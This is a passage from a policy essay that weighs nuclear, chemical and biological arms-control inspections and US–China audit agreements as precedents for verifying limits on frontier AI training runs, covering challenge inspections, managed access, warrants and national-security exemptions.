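The NPT could leave the nuclear powers largely uninspected because it was mainly meant to prevent new ones. An agreement to slow frontier AI would have to restrain the countries that are already ahead. If the United States and China could choose which data centres to open, a company in either country could carry out a forbidden training run in one that was not on the list, and inspectors might miss the project the treaty was meant to stop. That would matter more than nuclear inspectors losing track of some uranium in a country with thousands of warheads, which hardly changes the balance of power.

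A national-security exclusion would also cover more in AI than it does in nuclear energy. France said during the protocol negotiations that civil and military nuclear work was separate in some weapon states but overlapped in others. The overlap may be harder to avoid in AI, because one cluster of chips can serve both ordinary customers and an intelligence agency. The exclusion in the American nuclear protocol applies to any location "associated with" national security activities. With the same wording in an AI treaty, the United States could exempt an entire data centre because its armed forces rented part of it. It could instead choose to allow managed access, as the protocol permits at sites with both civil and secret work, but inspectors could not insist on this.

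A treaty with two classes of member could instead keep other countries from building frontier AI while the United States and China continued. Washington and Beijing might find this easier to accept, since neither would have to admit the other's inspectors. But it would do nothing about the race between them. Other countries would also have good reason to repeat the objection that Japan and West Germany made in 1967. A French or Japanese AI company would have to show inspectors its methods while its American and Chinese competitors kept theirs secret.

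Baker offers the best argument for accepting a partial offer anyway. He finds that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements followed weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections began with research reactors and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that has the legal authority to expand, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to.

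The United States and China might start by each listing a few civil data centres and letting inspectors choose among them. Both would gain experience escorting inspectors and testing monitoring equipment before much depended on the results. The voluntary offers give this idea some support. China's list of nuclear facilities more than tripled between 2003 and 2026, and inspections in the United States spread from power reactors to surplus bomb material.

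However, IAEA inspections have not spread to the active American or Chinese weapons programmes in more than 35 years. Habit also doesn't explain the biggest expansion of nuclear inspections, which followed the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear work. After Johnson's offer, more than 13 years passed before the IAEA first selected American facilities under it, whereas AI capabilities can change substantially within one or two years.

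A partial offer would be more useful for AI if the host country did not choose which sites to open. Satellite images and chip producers' sales records could help identify the largest data centres. The two governments could agree that every site above a certain size was eligible for inspection and let inspectors visit only a few each year. That would limit the number of inspections, as the nuclear agreements do, without telling a company in advance which buildings inspectors would never enter.

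## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspections inside private industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned factories in both the United States and China. The treaty is the closest precedent for AI in one respect, because chemical companies, like AI companies, have trade secrets to protect. It bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections. The Congressional Research Service (2001) called them the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, because they cover civilian as well as government facilities.

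### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections check plants that governments have declared. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry needs but a weapons programme could also use, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was used as a poison gas in the First World War. Members have to declare every plant that handles more than a set amount of these chemicals, so they cannot choose which plants to list, whereas the nuclear-weapon states can under the NPT. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that it is not making anything on Schedule 1.

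Members can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports how 28 experts from eight countries worked through the procedure. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 12 hours after receiving a request to stop the inspection, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes 31 votes, so a council member that abstains or is absent in effect votes for the inspection.

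The host learns the name of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108. The inspectors then have 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. The US Defense Department considers the full 108 hours an absolute right, but this view is controversial. A host that used all 108 hours would have at least five days between learning the name of the site and letting the inspectors in.

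During the wait, inspectors watch the gates and can search departing lorries, but not employees or their private cars. The risk that the host will remove evidence is tolerable at a chemical plant, because equipment is bulky and traces of a nerve agent are hard to remove. But an AI company could delete its logs in minutes, and an employee could leave with a copy of the weights in a pocket. An AI treaty would therefore need a much shorter wait, or records that the host could not alter, such as hashes from network taps.

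### Managed access at one plant

Tucker's experts tested the rules on an invented example, the Chamberlain plant, a state-owned complex of about 700 acres that makes farm chemicals and light machinery. In the scenario, the United States suspects the plant of making nerve agents because a worker told an American doctor so, two managers argued on the telephone about a shortage of ingredients, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. The OPCW plans to send 30 inspectors.

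Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) start with a briefing and a tour of the plant. They then interview managers and compare purchase orders, production records and overtime sheets with what the operator says the plant makes. They also take samples, but the OPCW estimates that a team can collect and analyse only about seven on site in the time allowed.

The inspectors and their hosts negotiate managed access on the spot. At commercial plants the most sensitive places are usually research laboratories and pilot plants, where companies try out new processes. The team might wait at the door of a pilot plant while one inspector walks through to confirm that it holds no weapons. At Chamberlain, the host lets the team into five of the 15 rooms in a confidential research laboratory, chosen at random. If only one room contained evidence, the inspectors would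 have a one in three chance of finding it. Some of the experts objected that random selection works best for identical spaces, such as storage bunkers. Several would have let the inspectors walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five.

Software on the OPCW's chemical analyser can also hide part of the results so that inspectors do not learn what a company makes. On the strictest of its five settings, it reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without naming it, so the chemist cannot tell whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores chemicals that are on none of the lists, so it would miss a new nerve agent. An AI monitor that gave only yes or no answers would have similar weaknesses. Inspectors could not distinguish a clean result from a faulty device, and the monitor might miss a new training method.

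British trial inspections provide some of the best evidence for managed access. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, concluded from exercises at British government sites that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. But the host may limit chemical inspectors' access to computer records, and in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in computer forensics. Both limits would matter far more in an AI laboratory, because chemical inspectors can also learn a lot from pipes, tanks and residues.

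A country that demands a challenge inspection may send an observer, who, unlike the inspectors, works for that country alone. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something. If the United States and China inspected each other's AI companies directly, every inspector would, like that observer, be there both to check compliance and to collect intelligence.

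### Why the chemical industry agreed

American chemical companies supported the treaty. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had also accepted its inspections, because the treaty amply protected secrets. Companies had helped develop that protection. During the negotiations, several governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants and used the results to write rules on confidential information. The companies could therefore judge the inspections from experience.

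American chemical companies also stood to lose money if the Senate rejected the treaty. It required members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect, and to restrict exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to them. The industry estimated that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year if the United States stayed out. Their factories in member countries would have faced inspections either way.

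An AI treaty could copy the trade penalties, for example by allowing members to sell advanced chips only to each other. The chemical industry was confident that inspections were harmless, but AI companies would be harder to convince. Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually do their work without studying the company's research, whereas whole-lab inspection would start with it. American drug companies, whose secrets were closer to what inspectors would have examined, were much less welcoming than chemical companies when governments tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons.

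### The American conditions

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The treaty forbids reservations, but the Senate claimed the right to make them in its first condition. President Clinton promised to carry out all 28 conditions.

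The U.S. Senate (1997) required warrants as one of its conditions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* therefore lets a plant's owner refuse inspectors "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue if the plant is on the declared list and the visit follows the treaty's rules. For a challenge inspection, it is a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Tucker notes that a site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants.

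A warrant requirement does not in itself violate the treaty, which obliges host countries to allow the greatest access they can, taking account of constitutional limits on searches. If a judge refused a warrant, the United States would still have to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

The ban on sending samples abroad, which appears in both the Senate's conditions and the 1998 law, is harder to defend. Inspectors may need an outside laboratory to identify a new chemical, and the ban would confine them to laboratories in the country they were investigating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, treaty supporters believe this undermines confidence in the results.

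The 1998 law conflicts most clearly with the treaty over the president's power to refuse an inspection. The law lets him deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the visit might threaten national security. Under the treaty, each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection, and a host with secrets is supposed to protect them through managed access. In 1997, eighteen months before Congress gave the president this power, the Senate had not asked for it and had told him to seek a challenge inspection urgently whenever he found that another country's violations threatened American security.

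The power to refuse inspections came from the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Treaty supporters had hoped to revise that provision before the bill became law, but Congress put the bill unchanged into a large spending act.

Critics called the American exemptions "treaty-breaking" and warned that other governments would copy them. Tucker found that most other countries' laws do not require a judge's warrant, so at least that exemption was not widely copied. It is less clear how many governments copied the exemptions on samples or refusals. These laws have weakened the treaty in principle, but no challenge inspection has ever tested them.

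### China's position

When China signed the treaty in January 1993, it declared that members should not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. American officials had already reached a similar view. The United States had once demanded inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites at "any time, anywhere", but it dropped the demand before the negotiations ended, a retreat criticized in the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification. It had made a similar retreat on the INF Treaty. The final rules gave both countries some protection through the Executive Council's vote, the 108-hour wait and managed access. The size of a country's chemical industry helps determine who sits on the council, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, and this helps China keep its seat.

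China has hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections, many of them in commercial plants. Because China could not pick the plants, these inspections are better evidence of its willingness to accept inspection than its nuclear record is. But the visits were mostly routine checks of declared sites, not searches for something the government had admitted hiding or a rival had accused it of hiding.

Some of the inspections concern weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. The treaty requires Japan to destroy them, and inspectors check its progress. The Executive Council was still reviewing that work in March 2026, when it received a briefing from Japan (OPCW, 2026). China has reason to welcome these inspectors because they help hold Japan to its obligations, so their access is weak evidence of what China would accept in its own laboratories.

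### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments were still using milder procedures in March 2026, when France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally requested clarification, and Russia responded eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

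Countries have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but had not asked for an inspection. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and filed a declaration that inspectors came to doubt. In June 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's new authorities added to the declaration munitions, facilities and storage sites that his government had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection instead of launching missiles at Syria.

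Andersson Sundén and colleagues think members do not use the procedure when a great power backs the suspect. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support. But Russia could not have stopped an inspection without 30 other votes on the council. A great power's backing is more useful after an inspection, when it can block punishment in the UN Security Council. Other governments have less reason to demand an inspection if they expect no punishment to follow.

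Tucker's experts were more concerned about the risks to the accuser. The accuser might have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. The inspection might also find nothing. A country that was cheating would probably keep inspectors out of any building that contained weapons, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught. The accuser could realistically hope for no more than a "whiff of cordite", and the accused could present an inconclusive report as proof of innocence.

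The OPCW says members have not used challenge inspections because they prefer missions designed for each case, which it has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. This explains the past decade better than the years before it. The risks to the accusing country explain the whole period, and they have probably grown as expectations for the first challenge inspection have risen. Lack of use has also left gaps in preparation. As of May 2025, 107 of the 193 members had not given the OPCW any information about which radio frequencies its inspectors could use.

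The OPCW's staff cannot fill the gap themselves. They have no authority to start an investigation, as the Director-General told the Executive Council in 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*). Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid this problem in an AI treaty by letting unusual readings from compute monitors trigger inspections automatically. A fixed annual quota of inspections, like the one in the INF Treaty, would also help, because American inspectors could use one of that year's visits on a Chinese data centre without accusing anyone.

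### What an American law on AI inspections would need

The 1998 law would be a natural starting point for Congress if the United States agreed to admit Chinese inspectors to AI laboratories. Some of its rules would need little change, such as those that require an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and allow the president to reject an individual inspector without court review.

Warrants would be harder. Judges could approve routine visits to declared data centres much as they would for chemical plants. But a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection requires evidence of a crime, so Congress would first have to make forbidden training runs a crime, as it did with chemical weapons. China would then have to provide enough evidence to convince an American judge, perhaps by exposing a spy inside the company. Beijing might see this as a way to keep its inspectors out, though American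 inspectors could face similar obstacles under Chinese secrecy laws.

Congress would also have to decide which records inspectors could read. The 1998 law excludes research data from inspections unless the treaty requires access to it. An AI treaty that limited research would have to require that access, so AI companies would lack a protection that chemical companies have.

A chemical company that believes an inspector has taken its secrets can sue the US government for damages. If it presents enough initial evidence, the government has to disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This test would work badly for AI, where competitors often reach similar results within months. American laboratories could sue after each new Chinese model is released, over secrets worth far more than a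 chemical process.

The U.S. Congress also provided for sanctions of at least five years against a foreign government that knowingly encourages a leak. The sanctions include bans on arms sales and commercial satellite exports, but the United States already denies China both, so they would not deter Beijing much. To deter China, an AI law would need a penalty that China does not already face.

Finally, American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. An American company could therefore break the law by letting a Chinese inspector read its controlled source code. Congress or the Commerce Department would have to write an exception for inspectors, which would allow Chinese officials to study technology that American companies may not sell to China.

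## Failed agreements on inspection: the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons protocol

Governments have also spent years negotiating inspections that never took place. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. The treaty they signed that August had no inspections because it did not ban underground tests, which would have required them. A complete test ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a plan to inspect for biological weapons.

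### Three inspections or seven

Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the air or at sea from a distance, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States said the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some tremors that it could not identify with instruments.

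The two sides had bargained for years over the number of inspections. In August 1960 Moscow proposed three a year after the Americans suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send spies. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The two men had talked informally and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven.

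In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. But he would not confine inspections to earthquake zones, as Khrushchev wanted, because a tremor anywhere else would be even more suspicious. He conceded that such a tremor might happen near a sensitive military base, but said the two governments could find some arrangement for those cases.

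Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three a year only to get an agreement. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Soviet Union believed that checking on a country's military activities before it had disarmed amounted to espionage. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and agreed on it in ten days. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. By then American officials had begun preparing for more powerful underground tests.

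### Who decides what is adequate

Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors picked among them at random. If one tremor was a nuclear test, three inspections would have a 3% chance of reaching it and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but no calculation can show that 53% is enough and 27% is not. That depends on how much harm ten secret tests would do and how strongly even a modest risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government.

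In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows this argument through the test-ban talks from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency to Bill Clinton's. As Daley describes the book, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable opinion, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

One example is decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. During the talks of 1958 to 1960, the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, asked a colleague, Albert Latter, to calculate how well it would work. Latter's tentative results suggested that it would make tests much harder to detect, and Eisenhower moved further towards a treaty that did not ban underground tests. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on guesses about the rock, the digging and whether radioactive gas would escape. Opponents of a ban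 chose the guesses that made cheating easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be and what a government would risk by trying it.

*The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares Gallagher's title, is harsher about later American governments. It argues that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw, when the real obstacle was that several administrations did not want to stop testing. This explanation fits 1963 less well, because Kennedy had asked his negotiator to seek the broadest possible ban, and Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections.

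### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, including those underground. It has its own worldwide network of monitoring stations, and any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious event. That member would have to produce evidence, some of which might be sensitive, and persuade 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's Executive Council (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). A country suspected of testing could therefore avoid inspection if 22 council members voted no or abstained. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

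The council would have four days to decide, and inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. Up to 40 of them could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases that seep up after an underground explosion. With further approval, they could stay for up to 130 days and drill for radioactive debris. Under managed access, the host could close off small areas containing secrets unrelated to testing.

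China helped make these inspections harder to start. Its negotiators wanted to require a two-thirds majority on the council, or 34 votes, while the United States wanted a lower threshold, and they settled on 30. China also objected to requests based on a country's own intelligence, which would favour the United States because of its satellites and sensors. The final text lets governments use what they learn from national technical means, provided they respect other states' sovereignty. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any use of espionage or human intelligence in verification. An AI treaty would raise the same dispute, because the first sign of a hidden data centre might well come from a spy.

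The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test again to keep its own weapons reliable. In a 2009 speech, President Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" (quoted in Graham and Hafemeister, 2009, *Nuclear Testing and Proliferation*), but he never brought the treaty to a vote. China says it supports the treaty, but foreign analysts generally think it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

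### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 President Trump called for the United States to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The CIA director and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said he was right that Russia and China were testing secretly, according to a newspaper report cited in *Proceedings December 2025* (2026). On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to restart its own tests, as NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports.

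The public evidence does not settle whether China conducted a secret test. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. But its stations can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026), so they could have missed a smaller one. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, also found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site that resembled neither an earthquake nor mining. The monitoring organisation replied that the data were insufficient to confirm this, according to Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*, which relays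 a Reuters report.

Even complete data might not settle whether a country had broken the treaty, because the treaty does not define an explosion. The United States limits itself to "subcritical" experiments, which use explosives on weapon components without starting a nuclear chain reaction. Lewis says Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small chain reactions.

An inspection is the obvious way to find out whether the suspected tests took place, but nobody can demand one while the test ban treaty is not in force. Washington and Beijing have looked for other ways. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had been talking privately about China's arsenal and the suspected tests (cited in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). The United States also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how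 to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

CNN reported in October, citing an unnamed source, that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear weapons laboratories and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The United States was also willing to consider visits to test sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026). Such visits are much easier to accept than inspections because the host can plan the route and decide what to show. Still, the proposal suggests that Beijing does not regard every American visitor to a weapons laboratory as an unacceptable risk.

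### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Tóth's text had three main parts. Members would declare the facilities most relevant to the convention, such as large vaccine plants and biodefence programmes, which develop protection against germ weapons. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random to check the declarations, and could make further visits to clear up discrepancies. A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation, at a facility or in an area where a disease had broken out.

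*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) estimates that governments would have declared about 2,500 facilities worldwide. Inspectors would have visited about 90 of them (3.6%) at random each year. That burden is light compared with what the same governments had already accepted for some chemical plants.

On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol, which more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had endorsed as a basis for agreement. He also rejected further negotiation along the same lines, and *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) calls the two decisions a "double rejection". The endorsements may overstate the support, because according to the Acronym Institute, some diplomats suspected others of praising the text to score "cheap points" when they expected Washington to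 reject it. Several governments were also still demanding an end to Western export controls on biotechnology, so the talks might have failed anyway.

### The American reasons and the replies

Mahley's first reason was that the protocol would not catch cheats. He said in the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of facilities that could make biological weapons, and that the list changed constantly. Inspectors would therefore visit only a small, almost random sample, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

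Pearson and colleagues answer that the protocol was never meant to list every laboratory. Surveys in Canada and Europe suggested that each country would declare a few dozen of the most important. Pearson and colleagues also say the United States was comparing the protocol with perfect verification when it should have compared it with the existing convention, under which governments had only press reports, intelligence and patchy voluntary declarations. This is a good reply to the claim that visits would be useless, but it is less convincing on deterrence, since a government could put a secret programme in a building it had no duty to declare. Inspectors could investigate that building only if somebody already suspected it.

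The second reason was biodefence. The United States had the largest programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley said declaring all of it would create a "truly unbearable" risk to national security information. But a partial declaration would let a cheating country hide weapons work in the exempted facilities. Pearson and colleagues point out that Washington was complaining about a gap left by exemptions it had itself demanded. Other countries with biodefence programmes had not objected, and the protocol text did not require anyone to reveal weaknesses in their defences.

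Some of the American programme would still have been hard to explain to an inspector. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Both projects were secret, and American officials called them defensive.

Mahley's third reason was commercial. He said a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the ordinary arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company protecting this information would have to hide so much that it might look guilty, and competitors could exploit the suspicion. Pearson and colleagues reply that similar predictions about the chemical weapons treaty had not come true in its routine inspections. They also found that only 16 of the more than 450 papers governments had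 submitted to the talks were American, and saw no sign in them that the United States was dissatisfied with the whole approach.

Not all American experts agreed with the rejection. Two weeks earlier, a witness named Leonard had told a House subcommittee that the protocol had faults but completing it would improve American security, according to the page in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that includes Mahley (2001).

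### China's position and Trump's proposal

China took part in the talks and, like many developing countries, wanted the protocol to ease restrictions on trade in biotechnology. It has since called repeatedly for negotiations on a legally binding verification system to resume. These calls are some evidence that Beijing accepts inspection in principle, but it has risked little by making them while Washington has refused to negotiate.

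In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. Nearly a year later the convention still had no standing system of international verification, according to Daley. AI could compare declarations with trade records and scientific papers, and might notice discrepancies that people had missed. But governments would still have to supply the sensitive data, and someone would probably have to visit a suspicious laboratory to find out what it was doing.

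### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

A useful way to compare these cases is to ask whether inspectors could tell forbidden work from permitted work without learning what the host most wanted to hide.

The inspections under discussion in 1963 could largely have been carried out without exposing secrets. An underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces that an earthquake does not, and inspectors can look for them without studying the bomb's design. Most of the other secrets were along the inspectors' route or at nearby bases, where the precautions Kennedy offered could have protected them. The talks still failed, so designing inspections that protect secrets does not guarantee an agreement.

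A ban on very small nuclear tests is harder to verify. A permitted subcritical experiment and a forbidden one with a tiny chain reaction can take place in similar tunnels. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably need instruments close to the experiment, which might also record details of weapon design.

The biological protocol did worse than the test ban, except in investigations of disease outbreaks. Scientists may grow the same microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors have to find out the purpose of the work. This case fits well with Vaynman and Volpe's account of technologies that are deeply embedded in industry and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

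Whether inspections would work in an AI laboratory would depend on the rule being checked. Inspectors could check a limit on the size of training runs without reading the company's research, but they could not check a ban on autonomous AI research that way. Defensive work would be especially hard to inspect, because a company that wants to know whether its model can break into computers has to let the model try, just as a biodefence laboratory may have to grow the germ it is defending against.

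One of Mahley's objections does not apply to AI. Only a few companies are developing frontier models, and they need large data centres, so inspectors would not have to choose among tens of thousands of possible sites. But this could change if better algorithms make dangerous training runs small enough to hide, like a nuclear test below 500 tonnes.

Washington and Beijing could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and limit only what they can check without entering laboratories. They might agree to cap very large training runs and leave research unrestricted. Companies would then have a reason to put more effort into research, much as the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. Underground tests did not make the ban on atmospheric tests harder to enforce, but AI research would steadily weaken a cap on training runs.

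## American checks inside China: company audits, exports and AI chips

American officials already carry out some checks inside China, under commercial rules instead of arms control treaties. The US audit regulator reads the files of Chinese accounting firms, after Beijing blocked it from doing so for more than a decade. The Commerce Department sends officials to check how Chinese companies use sensitive American products. Washington has also looked for ways to track American AI chips, and Beijing has objected. In each case the United States could withhold American investors' money or American technology that Chinese companies wanted.

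### Why China kept audit inspectors out

A company that sells shares on an American stock exchange must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has checked. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect those accounting firms, including foreign ones. PCAOB inspectors do not visit the listed company. They read the accounting firm's work papers, which record what it examined and how it reached its conclusions, and they interview the people who did the work. In 2022 more than 50 jurisdictions complied with these inspections and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises American stock markets and oversees the PCAOB.)

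China cited secrecy as its reason for restricting the inspections. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022), a law firm's briefing, explains that under Chinese rules from 2009, a foreign regulator needed approval to inspect on the mainland, and then had to let Chinese officials lead the inspection or rely on their results. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland accounting firm. Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and blacked out parts of others, saying they contained sensitive information or state secrets, and the PCAOB could not finish the inspection.

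Beijing denies that it refused access. Yi Huiman, then China's top securities regulator, said in 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators. His agency, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020).

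The disagreement was about who would control the audit papers. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China, Hong Kong determinations* quotes the American regulator's finding that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before PCAOB inspectors could see them. The PCAOB said it had encountered similar legal requirements elsewhere and had still reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. China's regulator replied that the report did not reflect its position objectively. Beijing wanted what Daley calls filterability, but after the pilot inspection the PCAOB had good reason to expect that papers would go missing during the review.

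### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in companies if a foreign government kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. The count started in 2021, so the first bans could come in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) estimates that about 200 Chinese companies, worth $1.3 trillion, had shares on American exchanges. The PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction in December 2021, and by November 2022 the SEC had conclusively identified 165 Chinese companies whose auditors it could not inspect. By then the Senate had also voted to cut the three years to two.

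China began cooperating with the PCAOB before the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations of mainland and Hong Kong accounting firms in March 2022, and from April the Chinese regulator helped it obtain documents. The two sides signed the agreement on 26 August, and PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out its three main terms. American inspectors would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities. They would see complete work papers and keep what they needed. They could interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits they chose.

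The Congressional Research Service thinks the 2020 law probably prompted the agreement. The timing supports this, because Washington had sought access for almost 20 years and obtained it only once China faced a penalty and a deadline for refusing.

The agreement also let Beijing say it had kept control. China's regulator said Chinese officials would obtain the papers, hand them over and take part in the interviews. The Americans would have to work from Hong Kong. The two governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders cannot tell which side described it more accurately. According to China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*, the agreement is formally reciprocal, so Chinese regulators may inspect accounting firms in the United States. Washington gave up little by agreeing to this, because American companies rarely list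 their shares in China.

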